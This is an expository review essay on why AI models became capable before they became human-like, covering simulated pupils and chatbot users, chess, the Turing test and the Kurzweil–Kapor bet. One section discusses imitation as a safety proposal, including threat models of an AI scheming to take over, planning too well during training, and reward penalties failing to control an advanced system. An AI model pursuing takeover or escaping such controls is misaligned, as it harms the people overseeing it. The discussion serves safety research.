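| Model | Relevant hint | Irrelevant hint | Generic reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
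| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Most models nearly always returned to the right answer, whatever the teacher had said. In one case, Qwen3-80B-Thinking received an irrelevant hint but still corrected itself by reasoning that an absolute value cannot be negative. Only the relevant hint mentioned this, so the model had solved the problem again with its own knowledge.

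In another version of the test, the models first had to explain how they had reached the wrong answer. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that fitted the misconception but still abandoned it as soon as the teacher replied, so ignorance of the misconception is not the whole explanation.

Do and colleagues report that more capable models were less faithful, but some of this negative correlation comes from how they calculated the scores. They measured capability by how often a model switched after the generic reply, and the selective flip score subtracts half of that number. The two Llama models scored higher mainly because they corrected themselves less often after the generic reply, perhaps because they could not solve the problem without help. They were hardly better at telling a relevant hint from an irrelevant one.

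The test also lacks a comparison with real pupils. A child who made a careless slip may well correct it after hearing "try again", and a child with a misconception may guess the right method from an unrelated hint. So real pupils would probably score less than 1, but it is hard to believe that 95% of those with a misconception would drop it after hearing only that they were wrong.

### Simulated users of chatbots

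Developers use simulated users to test and train chatbots without recruiting people for every conversation. They usually tell an assistant model to play the user. Real users often leave out details, phrase requests badly and stop replying once they have what they need, while assistants tend to be clear, complete and cooperative.

In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft instead trained a model to write the user's side of a conversation. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, added a short summary of what each user wanted, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict the user's messages and when the user would end the conversation. This section compares the resulting model, UserLM-8b, with two assistants told to play users.

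| Measure (out of 100) | Real users | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 94.0 | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary (lower is better) | 1.7 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy in ending the conversation when the real user did | – | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90.2 | 0.04 | 3.3 | 80.2 |
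| Leaves the user's own question for the chatbot to answer | – | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 |
| Keeps to the original request | – | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 |

The fifth measure shows most directly how a model's ability can make it worse at playing a user. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. A person who needed to ask the question could seldom answer it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer about 61% of the time.

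The results of Naous and colleagues support the claim that a better assistant is not reliably a better simulated user, but not their stronger conclusion that better assistants make worse simulated users. They say that GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini on two of the six measures, but in their published scores it did better on three: variety, overlap and the detector's result. The larger of two Llama assistants also did better on three, although two of those differences were negligible.

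When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, a GPT-4o chatbot's score on maths and programming tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The researchers consider the lower score a more realistic estimate of how the chatbot would do with people. That is plausible, but no real users attempted these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also conveyed only about 76% of the information in the original request, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o as the user, so some failures may be due to missing information rather than realistic phrasing.

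Two 2026 systems add a reasoning step before the simulated user's reply. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the model a character and goals, then train it on generated conversations and reward it for good strategy. Their hardest test uses tricks such as false urgency and appeals to money already spent. On a vulnerability scale where lower means less vulnerable, Qwen3-32B scored 66.4 without reasoning and 12.3 with it, and UserLM-R1 scored 4.5. UserLM-R1 is therefore a tougher negotiator, but not necessarily more realistic, because real people do fall for such tricks.

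*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) aims to match what a particular person would say. It argues against training a model to copy the person's wording, since the person could express the same disagreement as "bad idea" or through sarcasm. The model first describes the person's likely state, including their beliefs, emotions and stance, and then writes a reply. During training, an AI judge scores both steps against the real reply.

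On six collections of real responses, including book reviews, political comments and emails, a different AI judge gave HumanLM's replies an average score of 13.2%. The original Qwen3-8B scored 9.5%, and a version trained just to imitate people's replies scored 6.5%. In a live test, 111 people answered a Reddit post, then compared their answers with simulated ones. Of these participants, 55.9% rated HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. The judge's low scores are hard to interpret without a noise ceiling.

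Training a model to score well with an AI judge is also risky. Kang and colleagues cite research in which this training lowered the probability the model gave to people's real replies. *MIMESIS*, a simulated user published in October 2026, was trained partly on data from people who reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the answers, which is more direct evidence of what users were thinking.

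### Comparing prompts, training and restrictions

Prompting is the easiest remedy, and examples of human behaviour can make it more effective. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the complete answers of five participants before testing it. Examples from the same test made its scores more human-like than any of the three ordinary prompts did, but examples from a different test of short-term memory made little difference. GPT-5.4 had probably learned roughly when people fail at that test rather than how human memory works. If every new task requires human examples, researchers gain little from simulating the participants.

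Training can produce larger and more general changes. Do and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples of pupils who changed their answer only after a relevant hint. This raised its selective flip score by 0.555 on arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on a broader set of maths questions. Models trained on one set of questions also improved on the other. But GPT-4o mini had written the examples to the researchers' specification, so the models learned how the researchers thought a pupil should behave.

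Ross and Andreas also used artificial mistakes. Their method infers the misconception behind a wrong answer, simulates a pupil who holds it, and gives the example extra weight in training if the simulated pupil reaches the same wrong answer. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at simulating misconceptions from 40.8% to only 44.4%. Real records of pupils' errors might help more, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) lists several projects that train models to predict such errors.

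UserLM-8b provides the best evidence for training on human data. It beat a one-billion-parameter version on all six measures, so a larger model did better once it was trained to play the user. Training also worked better when it started from a base model than from an assistant. HumanLM shows a limit of this approach, because training a model to imitate people's replies made it worse at capturing their main points.

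Restricting a model's access to information suits memory tests, where the material can be taken away, but not misconceptions, because the knowledge that 182 − 125 is 57 is stored in the model's parameters. Even for memory, the restriction has to resemble the human one. A store with four slots, for example, loses the end of a list in a way people usually do not. Wang and colleagues did not train any models, so it is still untested whether training on people's recall errors would reproduce the human pattern more closely.

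## Why imitation can lag behind capability

Chess programs beat the world champion more than twenty years before any program could play like a human amateur. The order was reversed on trick questions, where a language model gave the typical human wrong answer before it could find the right one. The table compares all seven cases.

| Case | When machines passed people | Closest match to people so far | What narrowed the gap |
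|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No date, because casual chat has no right answers | Judges chose Llama-3.1-405B over a real person 56% of the time (50% is ideal) | A persona prompt |
| Chess | 1997, or 2005 on a stricter view | Maia-3 matches 57.1% of moves in blitz games | Training on human games, better network designs |
| Image recognition | Within a few years of 2012, on ordinary photographs | Claude Opus 4.6 has a kappa of 0.589 with people on silhouettes, compared with 0.489 between people | Training on images paired with text, or on maps of the features people use |
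| Reasoning puzzles | About 2022, with ChatGPT | The tempting answer made up 84% of davinci-003's mistakes and 89% of people's | Larger models at first, but later ones moved away again |
| Psychology experiments | No date, because many tasks have no right answer | Centaur's average loss is 0.44 nats, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' own models | Training on human choices |
| Surveys | No date, because opinions have no right answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 40.8 out of 100 at predicting how groups divide | Larger models, asking for percentages |
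| Acting less capable | Unknown, but by 2026 models could repeat 20 digits and people about 7 | Qwen3-8B with four notes matches people's spread of memory scores at 0.87 out of 1 | Limits on what a model can store; for simulated chatbot users, training on real users' messages |

Chess supports the claim that machines outperform people before they can imitate them, while the puzzles are evidence against it. The evidence from images is mixed, because CLIP came close to people's level of agreement on silhouettes when it was about as accurate as they were. Three other cases can't test the claim because they have no date for when machines passed people.

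### Human limits that machines lack

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that three limits shape human thought. People have little time to learn, since a lifetime contains less than a million hours of experience. Each person has a single brain with fixed computing capacity. And people can't copy the contents of one brain into another.

Griffiths uses these limits to explain features of human intelligence. People could not have survived if they needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger, so they have strong built-in expectations that let them learn from a few. Limited computation leads people to break problems into subgoals. For example, a computer can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the solution in a very large table. The fastest people need about 50 moves and work in stages, such as solving one side first,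 but their methods fit in a short booklet. Limited communication explains why people need language, teaching and institutions that pass on knowledge.

Machines don't have to share these limits. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, learned from several human lifetimes of simulated play. GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens of text, which would take over 5,000 years to say aloud at 150 words a minute. Developers can also copy what one system has learned directly into another.

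Griffiths attributes people's errors to limited computation, which forces them to use rules of thumb. In a framework called rational metareasoning, people choose how much to think as well as what to do, and the best choice maximises

expected value of the resulting action − cost of the thinking

Suppose a right answer to the bat-and-ball problem is worth 10 points. A snap answer is right 40% of the time, so it is worth 4 points on average. Checking raises accuracy to 95%, which raises the average to 9.5 points. A person who finds checking so tiring that they effectively lose 6 points would end up with 3.5, so they should give the snap answer. A machine that loses only 0.1 points by checking should always check.

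The memory tests fit this explanation well. Language models can look back at every digit in the prompt, and restricting them to four notes brought most of their scores closer to people's. Reading times also fit, since most of the models Oh tested predicted them best after about two billion tokens of training. At Griffiths's rate, that is about 25 years of non-stop speech, which is on the scale of a human life, although the agreement may be a coincidence.

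Differences between human and AI limits do not explain every AI mistake that a person wouldn't make. Image networks labeled a cat an elephant because texture was a useful clue in their training photographs, not because they had too much memory or computing power. Some human biases also appear in systems without human limits. For example, irrelevant numbers shifted the estimates of all seven models in Kraishan's study.

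A machine can also learn the effects of a limit it doesn't have. Dziwniel and Lu's chess network is never short of time, but when given a player's remaining time as input, it blundered almost exactly as often as people in time trouble. Different limits therefore explain why machines don't make human mistakes by default, but not why they couldn't learn to make them.

According to Griffiths, machines should resemble people most when they face all three limits at once. One example is a space probe that has to act by itself with little power and a slow connection to Earth. None of the seven cases tests a system like that.

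### Training for right answers

On questions that people often get wrong, a model cannot both answer correctly and match people's answers. In Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles, 38% of people's answers were right, 55% were the tempting wrong answer and 7% were something else. A model that assigned exactly these probabilities to the three kinds of answer would have an average loss of 0.88 nats when predicting people's answers, the lowest possible without knowing anything about the individuals.

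Suppose a developer then trains the model with a reward of one point for each right answer, and it learns to give the right answer 98% of the time and each of the other two kinds of answer 1% of the time. Its average reward rises from 0.38 to 0.98, but its loss on people's answers rises to 2.86 nats, because the reward gives no points for reproducing human mistakes.

Binz and colleagues describe post-training's harm to human-likeness as a form of "alignment tax", the loss of abilities that a model gained from predicting text. Researchers have proposed ways to reduce this tax on common benchmarks, but Binz and colleagues' results suggest that these methods do not preserve human-likeness. They call for new approaches that keep the base model's knowledge of human behaviour while producing a useful assistant.

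Such a model is possible in principle, because asking for the right answer is different from asking what people would say. Assistants already distinguish the two requests to some extent. When Hu and colleagues asked them to estimate how a group would answer, instruction tuning improved the predictions overall.

This explanation covers more of the cases than any other, including the puzzles, the psychology experiments, the simulated users and the stiff manner that made unprompted chatbots recognizable. It also covers chess and images if winning moves and correct labels count as right answers. In both areas, networks became more human-like when researchers trained them to be.

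But post-training can't be the whole explanation, because larger base models, which have had none, predict reading times worse than smaller ones do. Kang and colleagues also report that base models, like assistants, do poorly at playing characters with less knowledge than the model has.

### Is predicting people harder than being one?

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained only to predict human text could become more intelligent than the people who wrote it, because predicting a piece of text can take more intelligence than producing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that reads the product first has to factorise it to predict the primes. Similarly, a scientist sees the results of an experiment before writing them up, but the model has to predict them.

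Yudkowsky applied the same argument to mistakes. A model has to work out which mistake a particular person will make, while the person simply makes it. He compared the model to an actress who plays someone well enough to make the same errors without being equally error-prone herself. He concluded that GPT models face a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking like people.

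Turing's wrong sum shows why, on this view, imitation might come after capability. To predict what people will write, a model should give a high probability to the correct 105721, some to Turing's 105621 and almost none to 12, so being able to add is only part of the task.

In the comments, Jan Kulveit agreed that learning to predict text need not stop at human intelligence, but he objected to the comparison between the two tasks. He argued that human brains also predict what the senses will register next, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard as predicting text perfectly. Comparing them fairly therefore requires specifying how well each task is to be done. According to the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the Alignment Forum, people can live as people do but can't predict text as well as GPT-4, while GPT-4 has the opposite strengths, so the two tasks are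 hard to rank. A phone can store a 50,000-digit number that no one could memorise, but this does not make it more intelligent than its owner.

Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant that being human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. He was answering people who think a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. His critic accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion but still thought the argument for it was invalid.

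Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned how much the difficulty of perfect prediction matters when models are so far from achieving it. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which players see an encrypted version of the opponent's move before choosing their own. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random. The extreme difficulty of perfect play is therefore weak evidence of what the program has learned.

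The same caution applies to human mistakes, which Kulveit divided into systematic and random. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to copy the process that causes it. In the bat-and-ball problem, subtracting $1 from $1.10 gives the tempting answer of 10 cents, so a model can make the mistake without being able to solve the problem. No one can predict random mistakes, and the noise ceiling already allows for them.

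Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies best to mistakes that depend on facts about a person that the model has to infer. Consistent with this, the best models largely succeed in casual chat, where they only have to be believable strangers. Predicting a particular person's choices is harder, and adding the person's age, education and similar details made almost no difference on Psych-201.

A commenter in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* gave a more direct reason why imitation can lag. A program that pursues a goal needs to model people only as accurately as the goal requires, while an imitator also has to model the biases, quirks and irrelevant memories that affect what people do. The commenter suggested that this is why programs trained with rewards reach human level in multiplayer video games before programs that imitate people do.

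The original post's author replied that an imitator only has to model people in situations they will actually face, while a goal-seeking program must also consider what would happen if it acted differently. But the author agreed that learning chess from rewards takes far less intelligence and data than learning it by imitation. Chess programs support this, at least for human data, since AlphaZero needed no human games and Maia trained on millions.

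These arguments are about models trained only to predict people. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that developers now use many other kinds of training, which makes the debate less relevant to current models. For today's assistants, training for right answers is probably the more important cause of the lag.

### When the closest copy is the wrong one

*Against mimicry*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital, gives an example of how copying can go wrong when a machine can't do everything a person does. A person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

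Suppose the robot stacks the blocks slowly with probability s and otherwise fails. It never stacks them quickly and the person never stacks them slowly, so the two can do the same thing only when both fail:

chance of a match = 0.05 × (1 − s)

This is highest when s is 0, so a robot trained to match the person as often as possible will knock the blocks over every time.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the robot's behaviour and the person's gives a similar result. The divergence from the robot to the person is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, this divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. The divergence from the person to the robot, which is the direction used in training a base model, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks quickly. It therefore cannot be used to choose between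 robots.

Christiano writes that a robot that always fails is also the hardest to tell from the person, but on one natural measure it only ties for hardest. That measure, included in the table, is the accuracy of the best possible judge, who sees one attempt and knows that it is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's.

| Robot's behaviour | Chance of a match | Divergence from robot to person | Best judge's accuracy |
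|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 nats | 97.5% |
| Stacks slowly half the time | 2.5% | Infinite | 97.5% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time | 0.25% | Infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | Infinite | 100% |

The robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time is clearly the most useful copy of the person, because it succeeds and fails as often as the person does. A measure would rank it highest only if it counted slow and quick stacking as versions of the same action, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

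The example does not strictly apply to most of the seven cases, because a language model can write any text and a chess program can make any legal move. But a weaker version of the problem does occur when a model copies what is easy to match and misses what matters. When Wu and colleagues trained a model to imitate people's replies word for word, it captured their main points less well than the original model. Similarly, a chess program that always plays the most common human move leaves out the rarer blunders.

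### Imitation as a safety proposal

Christiano meant the example as an objection to a proposal for making AI safe. The proposed system, a "copycat", would predict what its user would do in each situation and then do it. It would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place.

Christiano thought some obvious objections had answers. It may be unclear what the user would do in the machine's situation, but the user could demonstrate by operating the machine remotely. If the user is not very good at the task, the machine could instead copy a person working with the help of another AI system.

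The blocks are a more serious problem because the user wants the robot to stack them slowly, which the user never does. If a robot can't match its user exactly, there is no guarantee that it will do only what the user would do, and such a guarantee would not even be desirable. Its behaviour will depend on how it approximates a goal it can't reach.

Christiano thought the sensible response was to return to maximisation. A machine could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could try to get the highest possible score from someone who rates its actions. Either approach, however, loses the simple guarantee that made copying attractive.

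*Just Imitate Humans?* treats the example as less damaging. It argues that a good predictor will learn as much of what the person does as it can. Wanting the robot to succeed in its own way means wanting a safe system that is better than a copy. Such a system would be welcome, but wanting one is not a reason to reject copies.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that defers to the person it is copying when it is unsure what they would do. It keeps a set of models of that person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator lets the person choose the rest of the time. For example, if one model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two options and another assigns 50% to each, the imitator takes the first option 50% of the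 time and the second 30% of the time, and lets the person choose the other 20% of the time.

They proved that if an event would be unlikely with the person in control, there is an upper limit on its likelihood with the imitator in control. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. In their toy example, it learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. It starts with about half a million possible models of the employee it is copying. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left.

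The proof assumes that the imitator and the person choose from the same actions, and that an accurate model of the person is among those the imitator considers. Christiano's robot doesn't meet the first condition because it can't stack quickly. The proof therefore provides guarantees for a careful imitator that can copy the person, but doesn't address the objection about one that can't.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue more broadly, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that an advanced imitator should be a good copy of a person. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction, so an imitator that did both would be an extremely poor copy. But since no one has ever had that much power, there is little evidence of what a person would do with it.

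Cohen and Hutter reject the argument that a model able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might make plans of its own. They reply that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. A planner inside the model might work out which emails to send to have computers made, but no one will make them unless something sends the emails.

Another argument, which they attribute to Krueger, depends on the order in which a system learns. Achieving a goal optimally may be a simpler idea than achieving it as a person would, so an imitator might learn to plan too well. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to explain all the human behaviour it has seen, and that behaviour is plainly not optimal. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a commenter worried that a neural network might still go through a dangerous period during training, after it had learned to plan but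 before it had learned human limitations.

In that case, a model would become capable before it became human-like within a single training run. None of the seven cases tests this directly. The bat-and-ball results suggest that human-likeness can also come first, but simple puzzles are weak evidence about long-term planning.

The defence covers only systems that purely imitate people. Today's assistants do not, because developers also train them with rewards, often adding a penalty for moving too far from the base model's predictions. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced system when the base model only predicts what a trusted person would do. An assistant built from a safe imitator would therefore not necessarily be safe.

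### Decades of building machines to win

Imitation may also have lagged because few people worked on it. Programmers spent decades trying to make computers win at chess before anyone seriously tried to predict amateur moves. Some later attempts at imitation succeeded with little effort. Centaur took five days to train, and GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona.

This neglect was partly a reasonable choice. Griffiths notes that early AI researchers took inspiration from human problem-solving and emphasised breaking tasks into subgoals. But giving a system more data was often easier and more successful than building in good assumptions, a finding researchers call the "bitter lesson". Developers who wanted capable machines therefore had little reason to make them think like people.

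It is hard to tell whether imitation lags because of a lack of effort or a lack of data. A chess program can produce new training games by playing against itself, but only people can produce records of human play, and they do so at human speed. The same is true of survey answers, results of psychology experiments and maps of where people look in a picture. When machines learn to win, they can escape the limit on time that Griffiths describes, but they can't escape it entirely when they learn to imitate people.

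Programmers have been writing chatbots that try to seem human since the 1960s, so neglect is a poor explanation for the lag in imitating conversation. Early chatbots failed because they were not capable enough, whereas GPT-4.5 only needed to be told what manner to adopt. Psychologists had also been building models of human choices long before Centaur improved on them, so neglect does not fully explain the lag in psychology experiments either. In chess, progress since Maia has been slow despite years of deliberate work, although the noise ceiling may be part of the reason.

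### Models that learned the mistake first

Early language models are the main counterexample to the idea that AI systems become capable before they become human-like. Davinci-003 usually gave the tempting answer to the puzzles and seldom the right one. Binz and colleagues cite several studies that similarly found human-like biases in early models and more rational behavior in newer ones, which had more extensive post-training.

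No one had to train davinci-003 specifically to make these mistakes, so making a model human-like does not always take special effort. The mistake was also easier to learn than the solution, though one might expect the opposite from Yudkowsky's argument.

The most important difference from chess is probably what the systems learned from. Deep Blue relied on search and hand-written rules, and AlphaZero learned from its own games, while davinci-003 learned mainly from human-written text. CLIP's results on silhouettes and GPT-3.5's on blitz moves fit this pattern, since both also learned from human text.

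Imitation therefore seems to lag most when machines become capable without learning from people, or when later training replaces what they learned from people with right answers. But some lag can remain even in models that learn from human text. The models that repeat 20 digits without a mistake learned from human writing, which contains little evidence of how people forget. For example, someone copying a phone number into an email can look at it while typing, so the email doesn't show how well they remember it.

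## Whether human-likeness is a useful milestone

Turing thought that success in his imitation game would show that a machine thinks, but he did not treat failure as proof that it doesn't. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, even though he can think, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing considered this a very strong objection to his game, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway.

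A milestone based on the imitation game could come very late, because a machine might outperform people at most intellectual work and still fail when its arithmetic is too accurate to pass as human.

How much a machine shows by passing the Turing test also depends on how it was prepared. *The flawed Turing test* compares the test to a school inspection in which the inspector is impressed by the pupils' answers, then learns that the school has spent three years teaching only the few topics the inspector always asks about. A pass would mean far more if the machine had been designed to track rats across a city, because nobody would have prepared it for the test.

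Suppose a broadly intelligent system would pass a test of human-likeness 90% of the time. If an unprepared narrow system would pass 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is broadly intelligent by 90. If preparation raises the narrow system's pass rate to 60%, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

Learning to predict human text is good preparation for Turing's game, even though OpenAI did not build GPT-4.5 to win it. Jones and Bergen also wrote the persona prompt specifically for the test. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats is therefore weak evidence of broad intelligence. A longer test with better judges would be harder to prepare for.

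### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor designed a version of the Turing test, which checks whether a computer can pass as human in conversation. Kurzweil bet Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass it by the end of 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice.

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. Three judges each hold text conversations with one computer and three people they don't know. Every conversation lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

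- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

A committee chooses the judges and settles the details. Each man either sits on the committee or names someone to take his place, and these two members choose a third.

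Even a perfect imitation could fail this test by bad luck. In Jones and Bergen's two-player experiment, judges recognised real people as human in only 67% of chats. If the judges in the bet were no better and decided independently, a computer exactly as convincing as a person would win over at least two of them with a probability of

0.67³ + 3 × 0.67² × 0.33 ≈ 0.75

It would therefore fail the first condition about a quarter of the time, and could also fail the second by chance. Two hours of conversation should help judges recognise people more reliably, which would reduce this problem. Kurzweil can also call extra sessions before 2029 if he finds the money, so a computer could have several attempts.

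*Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002) argues that the Turing test covers everything people can talk about, including what it is like to have a body, feelings and a personal history. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect SAT score, because he thought this depends on remembering facts. But he thought most human knowledge comes from experience and that people never write it down, so a machine could not get it by reading. A smart judge "bent on exposing" the computer would ask about this kind of knowledge.

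In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling argument. He replied that future machines would have real or virtual bodies and could learn by dealing with people and watching them interact online. He agreed that a machine's different history would be a handicap, since even people find an invented past harder to defend than a real one. He concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for a person in a valid test.

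Kapor was right that machines would do well in exams before they could pass this kind of questioning. But he seems to have underestimated how much they could learn from text. Few people write down that they would miss the false assumption in a question about Moses and the Ark, yet davinci-003 missed such assumptions about as often as people do. Models with a suitable persona also convinced judges in casual conversation that they were human, despite having had no body or childhood.

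If a machine has to surpass people to pass the test, as Kurzweil argues, it will reach human-level intelligence some time before it wins him the bet, so the bet is a poor early sign of that milestone.

Kurzweil has also been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. After Eugene Goostman's reported pass in 2014, he declined to claim victory, objecting that the chats lasted only five minutes and that the program's choice of character in effect restricted the conversation. When he tried the program himself and asked how many marbles he would have if he added two to a bowl of two, it answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the number.

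Ray Kurzweil said in *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from about seven years before the deadline, that a valid test should last for hours and that even an average engineer might not know enough about computers to judge it. He expected a large language model to pass, but only after it got better at multi-step reasoning. One model he described could work out how many legs ten elephants have but seemed not to understand the same question about eleven. Fridman asked whether all people would understand it, and Kurzweil agreed that the standard depends on which people the machine has to match.

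Turing expected that machines could be recognized because they were too good at arithmetic. This is the more likely problem for current models, although earlier ones could be recognized because they were too weak at it.

### Questions that depend on a human life

The psychologist Robert French thought that no amount of reasoning ability would get a computer through a properly conducted Turing test. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he accepted the philosophical claim in Turing's paper that any machine able to pass must be intelligent. He criticized Turing's practical claim that someone could build such a machine in the fairly near future.

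French's argument rests on what he called subcognitive questions, which probe people's unconscious associations. For example, an interrogator might ask how well the invented word "Glunk" would suit both a perfume and a drain cleaner. Most people would probably prefer it for the drain cleaner, though few could explain why. An interrogator who had already asked the public many such questions would know how people's answers vary, and could check whether a witness's answers fit.

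French concluded that the Turing test will always expose a computer that has not experienced the world as a person has. He also thought that nobody could modify the test to measure intelligence in general, because human thought depends too closely on the human body and its experiences. Some people had proposed a stricter test in which the machine must also match a person physically. French's *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) argues in response that the ordinary typed version is already too hard for any machine that is not a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of ourselves".

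The first attempt to answer such questions from text alone came in 2001, when Peter Turney claimed that a program could find human-like answers by counting how often words appeared together on 350 million web pages. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that the program failed even on simple questions because it could not account for context or how the words were related. For example, "hot" and "cold" often appear together although they are opposites. The paper adds that a clever interrogator could still expose a program that answered many of these questions correctly.

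The criticism of Turney's program does not directly apply to language models, which use the whole context of a word. The closest modern evidence is Zhang and colleagues' word-association test, where human judges did little better than chance at telling people from machines. But those judges saw one answer at a time, while French's interrogator would compare many answers with a record of how people respond. In the same research, simple classifiers did much better than the human judges.

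The number of questions an interrogator needs depends on how closely the machine matches people. Suppose that people give the most common answer to a question 60% of the time and a machine gives it 50% of the time. The average evidence from one human answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats

An interrogator who starts at even odds needs ln 20, or about 3 nats, of evidence to reach 20 to 1, which takes roughly 150 questions. Five minutes is too short for that, but the two hours the bet allows would be just enough, at 48 seconds a question. If the machine gave the common answer only 20% of the time, the interrogator would need only eight or nine questions.

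French may therefore be right that a sufficiently patient interrogator can always find a difference, but recent results give less support to his explanation. Zhao and colleagues' statistical model distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's mainly by their punctuation and typing errors. Those differences come from how GPT-5 writes and have no obvious connection with its lack of a body.

### Signs that stop mattering

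Becoming indistinguishable from people may not be a useful milestone for AI systems if some difference will always remain. Sempere (2023) makes this argument in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, using the test that distinguishes androids from people in the film *Blade Runner*. The androids pass easily as human in most situations, and only questions about very specific emotions and memories expose them.

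Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, expected that the flaws that identify AI systems would not lessen their effect on the economy, including on the work of artists. Image models might continue to draw hands and teeth badly or make everything slightly too pretty. Language models might continue to write blandly, repeat favourite phrases, miss recent news, or know little about things people rarely discuss, such as their private fears. Sempere was using a picture of himself that an image model had edited, and its flaws did not make it less useful to him.

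Results since then fit the first part of his argument quite well. Length was a telltale sign of GPT-4's answers. That sign had almost disappeared by GPT-5, but others remained.

The chess engine Stockfish plays moves that people would not consider, and a strong player could easily tell it from a human opponent. This does not make it less useful for analysing games. Such moves would be a serious fault in Maia, a chess engine designed to play like a person.

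Sempere's argument therefore depends on what someone wants from the system. Conversely, a machine could pass a demanding Turing test and have little economic effect if it cost too much to run or regulations prevented firms from using it.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters still use long Turing tests to mark progress. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, posted the question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* in 2022. In October 2025, the median answer from 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029. The site's forecasts also included an 85% chance that an AI would complete the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet before 2030.

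These two figures are hard to reconcile if both tests are equally difficult. A median of 10 May 2029 means a 50% chance of a pass by that day. For the chance to reach 85% by the end of that year, there would have to be a 35% chance that the first pass comes in the remaining months, which number fewer than eight. Forecasters may think the bet's test is easier, or different people may have answered the two questions.

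Traders on the prediction market Manifold were less confident about the bet. In July 2025, they put Kurzweil's chance at 60% in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* The market pays out on yes only if the foundation administering the bet announces that Kurzweil has won. A trader might expect machines to be good enough by 2029 but doubt that anyone will hold the test properly and declare a result in time. The difference from the other forecast could also just reflect the date and the small number of traders.

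Forecasts of when AI will pass this test have changed a great deal. In the podcast, Kurzweil recalled that AI experts polled in 1999 expected it to take 100 years on average, and that a fifth of them thought it would never happen. He predicted 2029 at the time and has kept to that date.

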